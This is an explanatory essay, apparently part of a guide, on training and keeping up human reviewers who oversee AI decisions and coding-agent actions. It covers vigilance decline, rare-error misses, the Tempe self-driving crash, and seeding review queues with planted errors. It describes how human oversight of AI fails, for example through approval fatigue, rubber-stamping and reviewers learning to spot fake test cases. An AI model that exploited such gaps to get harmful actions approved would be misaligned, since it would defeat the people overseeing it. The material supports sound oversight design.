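| 1 | Watches | Watches an experienced officer review files |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor in the room | Decides, and a colleague reviews every decision before it takes effect |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor on call | Decides alone, can ask a colleague at once, and has a sample reviewed the same day |
| 4 | Acts without supervision | Decides alone |
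| 5 | Supervises others | Reviews trainees' decisions |

People are often expert in some parts of a job but not others, so the agency should make this decision separately for each kind of judgement. Test results can set the minimum for each stage. Supervisors then assess what a test can't easily show, such as whether the officer notices when a case is beyond her and asks for help. An officer who passed every test but never asked a question in three months at stage 2 should probably stay there.

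Staged entrustment limits the harm from wrongly certifying an operator, because a second person still reads the operator's first real files. Each reviewed decision also adds to the small sample of evidence from the test. Nobody appears to have tested whether staged entrustment makes people better at overseeing AI. In medicine, supervisors differ in how strict they are, and they may trust trainees they know and like.

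Stage 2 protects claimants only if the colleague works through the file himself. If he approves the trainee's decisions because she seems careful, he is complying with her as she might comply with the machine. The agency can check for this by having him decide a few of the files before he sees her answers. It should not leave the final decision to the team leader, who has a backlog and will be tempted to move people to stage 4 early. A small group that includes someone from outside the team can review the test results and the supervisors' notes together, and move an officer back a stage if her decisions get worse or the system changes.

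## Maintaining judgement on the job

During her certification tests, the officer knew that errors were coming and that someone was counting them. She has no such reminders in ordinary work, where nearly every output is right and looks much like the last. She can start missing errors even if she remembers everything she learned.

### Why certified operators get worse

Attention fades during a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on. He had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Tiredness alone doesn't explain lapses in checking. In a later experiment, engineering students who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an automated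 aid more carefully than they did in the daytime, apparently to compensate, though they did worse at a side task.

People miss what they are looking for much more often when it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same *low-prevalence effect* when people searched baggage X-rays and mammograms, examined skin lesions, and looked for hazards while driving.

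When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, and they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's threshold for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true increase in the threshold may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

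The effect also appears in hospitals. Researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists missed fewer when they later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer. One of the researchers suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. He adds that people can't eliminate the effect by telling themselves the search is important.

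Several obvious remedies have failed too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the low-prevalence effect persisted when experimenters made people wait before answering or showed them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Letting people correct themselves may work better. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. An agency could delay each acceptance by a few minutes and give the officer a button to undo it.

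The evidence that people become careless when an aid has been reliable for a long time is weaker. In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, trust in the automated aid rose as it kept diagnosing correctly, and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one early failure. Contrary to what Manzey and colleagues expected, a longer run of correct diagnoses didn't produce more errors. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty.

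In one experiment with 56 students, people gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, and went on opening more than 90% of the essential ones. This was a sensible way to save effort. Skipping essential checks is dangerous, but when a system is reliable, usually nothing goes wrong, so the operator has no reason to start checking again. These experiments lasted a few hours, whereas an officer's trust builds up over months.

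### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

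The vehicle had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency, and relied on the operator instead. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console when the trip began. She looked up about a second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

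All three causes of decline bear on this case, though not equally. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which fits the explanation based on trust. Rarity probably contributed too, since the operator of a car that handles nearly everything seldom has a reason to act, but the investigators did not measure that. The crash is a poor example of attention fading over a watch, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Supervising the car seems to have left her attention free for something else from the start.

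The NTSB also found that the operator's experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash, so another lesson on the system's limits would probably not have prevented it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, so paying attention would have prevented the crash or could at least have reduced the impact.

Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and had gone from two operators in each vehicle to one. A camera recorded the operator's face, but the company rarely reviewed such recordings. A supervisor who watched ten minutes of video a week might have noticed a phone on the console long before the fatal crash. The NTSB listed ineffective oversight of operators and the lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes. Nation Thailand reported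 that the NTSB later wanted federal officials to check that companies' test plans included "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement".

### Threat image projection

Airports have a way to monitor attention when real threats almost never appear. *Threat image projection* inserts false threats into the stream of bags that a screener examines. It works like this:

1. The software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener knows that this happens, but not when.
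2. She decides whether the bag contains a threat.
3. If she reports the false one, a message immediately tells her that it was a test. If she misses it, the system records the miss and can tell her that too. Someone still has to clear the real bag, which could contain a real weapon.
4. Her supervisor reviews her results each month.
5. If they fall below a set standard, she has to take remedial training.

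A *seeded case* is a case with a known answer placed among real ones. A screener's score shows how often she catches seeded threats on an ordinary shift, which an annual test can't show.

Airports have used the system widely, mainly for training and monitoring, but there seems to be little published evidence on whether it helps screeners find more real weapons. That would be hard to establish because nobody has a complete list of the weapons screeners missed. The score leaves out false alarms, so a supervisor also has to look at how many harmless bags a screener stops.

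In a laboratory study by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like an L. The main task had 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and students got no feedback on them. Students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Whether the extra displays were scattered through the task or grouped in the middle made no reliable difference. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

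A later experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people looking for a T or an O. Seeded displays raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, again without a significant change in false alarms. People looked earlier at items resembling the target most common in the seeded displays, but they did not inspect more of the display.

The main limitation is that seeding one type of error may not help people find others. In another experiment, with 160 people, those who saw seeded Ts but never seeded Os became no better at finding real Os. An agency that seeds only wrongly stopped payments should therefore not expect its officers to get better at noticing a letter about suicide. Officers need the most help with rare types of error. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening phone game, found that players detected the rarest items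 very poorly.

The timing of feedback also matters. Becker and colleagues concluded that seeding works by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Caruso and colleagues found that studies with feedback after every search reported a larger low-prevalence effect than studies with none. Their explanation is that nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. So an agency should tell an officer promptly about a seeded error, but shouldn't confirm each of the hundreds of sound outputs she accepts.

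### Seeding an AI reviewer's queue

Suppose the benefits agency also uses AI to draft short notices to claimants, and a reviewer checks 200 of them a day. One in 1,000 contains a serious error, so she gets about one a week. If she misses it, the agency may never find out. Seeding her queue with planted errors at a rate of 2% adds four wrong notices a day.

| Over twenty working days | Without seeding | With seeding |
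|---|---|---|
| Notices reviewed | 4,000 | 4,080 |
| Real errors | About 4 | About 4 |
| Seeded errors | 0 | 80 |
| Share of notices with an error | 0.1% | 2.1% |

If she catches 64 of the 80 seeded errors, her catch rate is 80%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 80), or about nine percentage points. Four real errors are too few to give such an estimate, even if someone found them all. Nine points is still a wide margin, and a fall from 80% one month to 70% the next could be due to chance. If the seeds cover four types of error, each type gets only 20 a month, and the margin for one type is about 18 points. The agency should combine several months of results before it draws conclusions about a particular weakness.

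The agency also needs to track her false alarms. If she rejects two sound notices a day, that makes 40 a month, and a colleague can recheck them all. The agency should also mix in some correct notices that look suspicious, such as one with an unusual but accurate date.

Seeding at this rate measures attention better than it restores it. In the experiment with 102 students, the scattered extra displays made up one-sixth of the total and raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. The share of the reviewer's notices that contain errors rises only to 2.1%, which is still low enough for her to miss many of them. She could also spend about 20 minutes at the start of each shift on ten practice notices, five of them wrong, with feedback on each. The laboratory results support the idea, but nobody appears to have tested it on people who review AI output.

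Reviewers will learn to recognise badly made fakes. A seeded notice may have a reference number from the wrong series, or colleagues may warn one another about a seed they have already seen. The agency should build seeds from errors its system has made, invent the personal details, and retire each seed after a few uses. It can also ask reviewers to guess which of last week's notices were seeded. If they do clearly better than chance, their scores on seeded notices partly measure how well they spot fakes.

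The extra work from seeded cases depends on how long each case takes. Four notices a day at two minutes each add about eight minutes. Four difficult benefit claims at 25 minutes each would add an hour and forty minutes, so an agency should seed those far less often and accept that measurement will take longer. Seeded cases must also count towards the daily target, or reviewers will fall behind on it because they are being tested.

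Keeping reviewers' trust is harder. Some experimenters have improved detection by falsely telling people that they had missed targets, but staff would be right to distrust an agency that lied to them in this way. Before the programme starts, the agency should tell reviewers roughly how many seeded errors to expect, what the scores are for and who will see them. With four seeded errors a day and one real error a week, about 95% of the errors a reviewer finds will be seeded, and she may start to treat a real one as another test. She should therefore have to complete the usual steps before she learns that a case was seeded.

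Seeded cases must never affect a real claimant. Airports add false threats to X-ray images of real bags, but an agency that altered the recommendation in a live claim could stop someone's payments if the software failed to restore it. Entirely fictional files with no bank account or postal address are safer. The software should give each seed a hidden label and block the seed from the payment system whatever the officer decides. Calls about the file should go to a trainer. The safeguarding team needs a way to identify a seeded letter about suicide before it sends anyone out, and analysts have to remove all seeds from the agency's statistics and from any data used to retrain the AI. If the software loses track of a seed, the programme should stop until somebody finds it.

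### Approving an agent's actions

A programmer who supervises a coding agent has a worse version of the notice reviewer's problem. If the agent asks for permission 30 times an hour, she answers 210 requests in a seven-hour day, and each one interrupts work she wants to finish. If one request in 1,000 would do serious harm, she will see about one of those a week.

In early 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users were more likely than new ones to let the agent run without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have learned to supervise better, by watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often, or grown tired of approving each action. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it, which would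 make experienced users a select group.

Usage data of this kind can't show which explanation is right. In the example above, a programmer who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them, and one who never read any would approve 100%. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, since a user may stop an agent because it is about to delete a folder or because she thought of a better name for a variable. To measure judgement, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful, what the user could see at the time, and which harmful actions she let through.

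Reducing the number of requests should help more than telling users to read each one. The agent could read files and run tests without asking, in an isolated copy of the project with no passwords or internet access. If that cuts 210 requests a day to 15 without removing any harmful ones, the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 1.4%. The agent should ask only before actions that are hard to undo or that affect something outside the copy, such as deleting data, sending a message or spending money. In each request, it should state what will change and whether anyone can reverse it.

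This arrangement moves some of the judgement to whoever decides which actions are harmless. A command that looks like a routine test may delete files if someone has altered the test. Organisations should therefore keep backups and have a specialist review samples of the actions that ran without a request for approval.

Seeding can work here too. The software occasionally shows the programmer a harmful request that the agent did not make. If she approves it, the software blocks the command and explains what it would have done. The seed must stay out of the agent's record of the task, or it may interfere with the work that follows. A click on "approve" doesn't show whether she understood a request, so for a sample of ordinary requests, the software can also ask her to say what the command will do before she approves it.

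### A schedule for recurrent training

No trial shows how often people who oversee AI need retraining. The benefits agency could start with this schedule and adjust it as results come in:

| When | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Every half-hour or so | Switches between reviewing and another task, such as telephoning claimants |
| Every week | Spends 20 minutes with a colleague on one missed seed, one wrong override and one difficult file |
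| Every month | Sees her catch rate and wrong rejections, with the margins of error |
| Every three months | Spends half a day on simulated failures she has not seen before, on objecting to a team leader, and on files without the AI |
| Every year | Retakes the certification test with new files |

The quarterly session maintains the officer's skill at working without the system as well as her attention. Officers should also get extra training, without waiting for the next session, after events such as a new version of the system, a long absence, a move to a different kind of claim, a run of successful appeals, or a serious error anywhere in the agency. If one officer's catch rate drops, the manager should talk with her, but if ten officers' rates drop in the same week, the manager should first check the workload, the screen and the system.

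Seeds only contain errors that the agency already knows about, so officers also need to hear how real decisions turned out. Appeals are a biased source, because many people who wrongly lose a payment never appeal. Each month the agency could pick a random sample of decisions from three months earlier, including ones where officers accepted the recommendation, and contact the claimants to find out what was true. The officers would hear the results together at the monthly meeting, and the agency could turn any new types of error into seeds.

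After a serious error, the review should cover more than the officer. Gaube and colleagues divide the influences on oversight into human, technical and organisational factors, and the Tempe investigation covered all three. For a wrongly stopped payment, investigators could ask:

- What did the officer look at, and what did she think it meant?
- What did the system show her, and was the decisive document available?
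- How many files did she have that day, and could she have stopped the payment?
- Would her colleagues have caught the error?

They can answer the last question by putting a disguised copy of the file in several colleagues' queues. If four out of five miss it, retraining one officer will achieve little.

The agency also needs a fair rule for withdrawing certification. Suppose the notice reviewer's job requires a catch rate of 75%, or 60 of the 80 monthly seeds. A reviewer whose true rate is 80% will fall below 60 about one month in ten by chance. Over a year, she has roughly a three-in-four chance of at least one such month, so a manager who withdrew certificates after a single bad month would lose many good reviewers.

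A better rule has two levels. If she catches between 52 and 59 seeds, she gets coaching, and the manager combines her results with the next month's before deciding. If she catches 51 or fewer, she stops deciding alone, because a reviewer with a true rate of 80% would almost never score that low, while one whose rate had fallen to 60% would in about four months out of five. The agency should set a similar limit for wrong rejections.

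Some failures, such as repeatedly approving files without opening them, justify immediate suspension whatever the score. The agency should first check whether the reviewer had time to open them. Suspension should apply only to the kind of decision where she failed. For those decisions, she should return to stage 2, where a colleague reviews every decision before it takes effect. She keeps her pay, can challenge the result, and gets her certificate back when she passes a new set of cases. If she could lose her job over a low score, she and her colleagues would have a strong reason to share the answers to the seeded cases.
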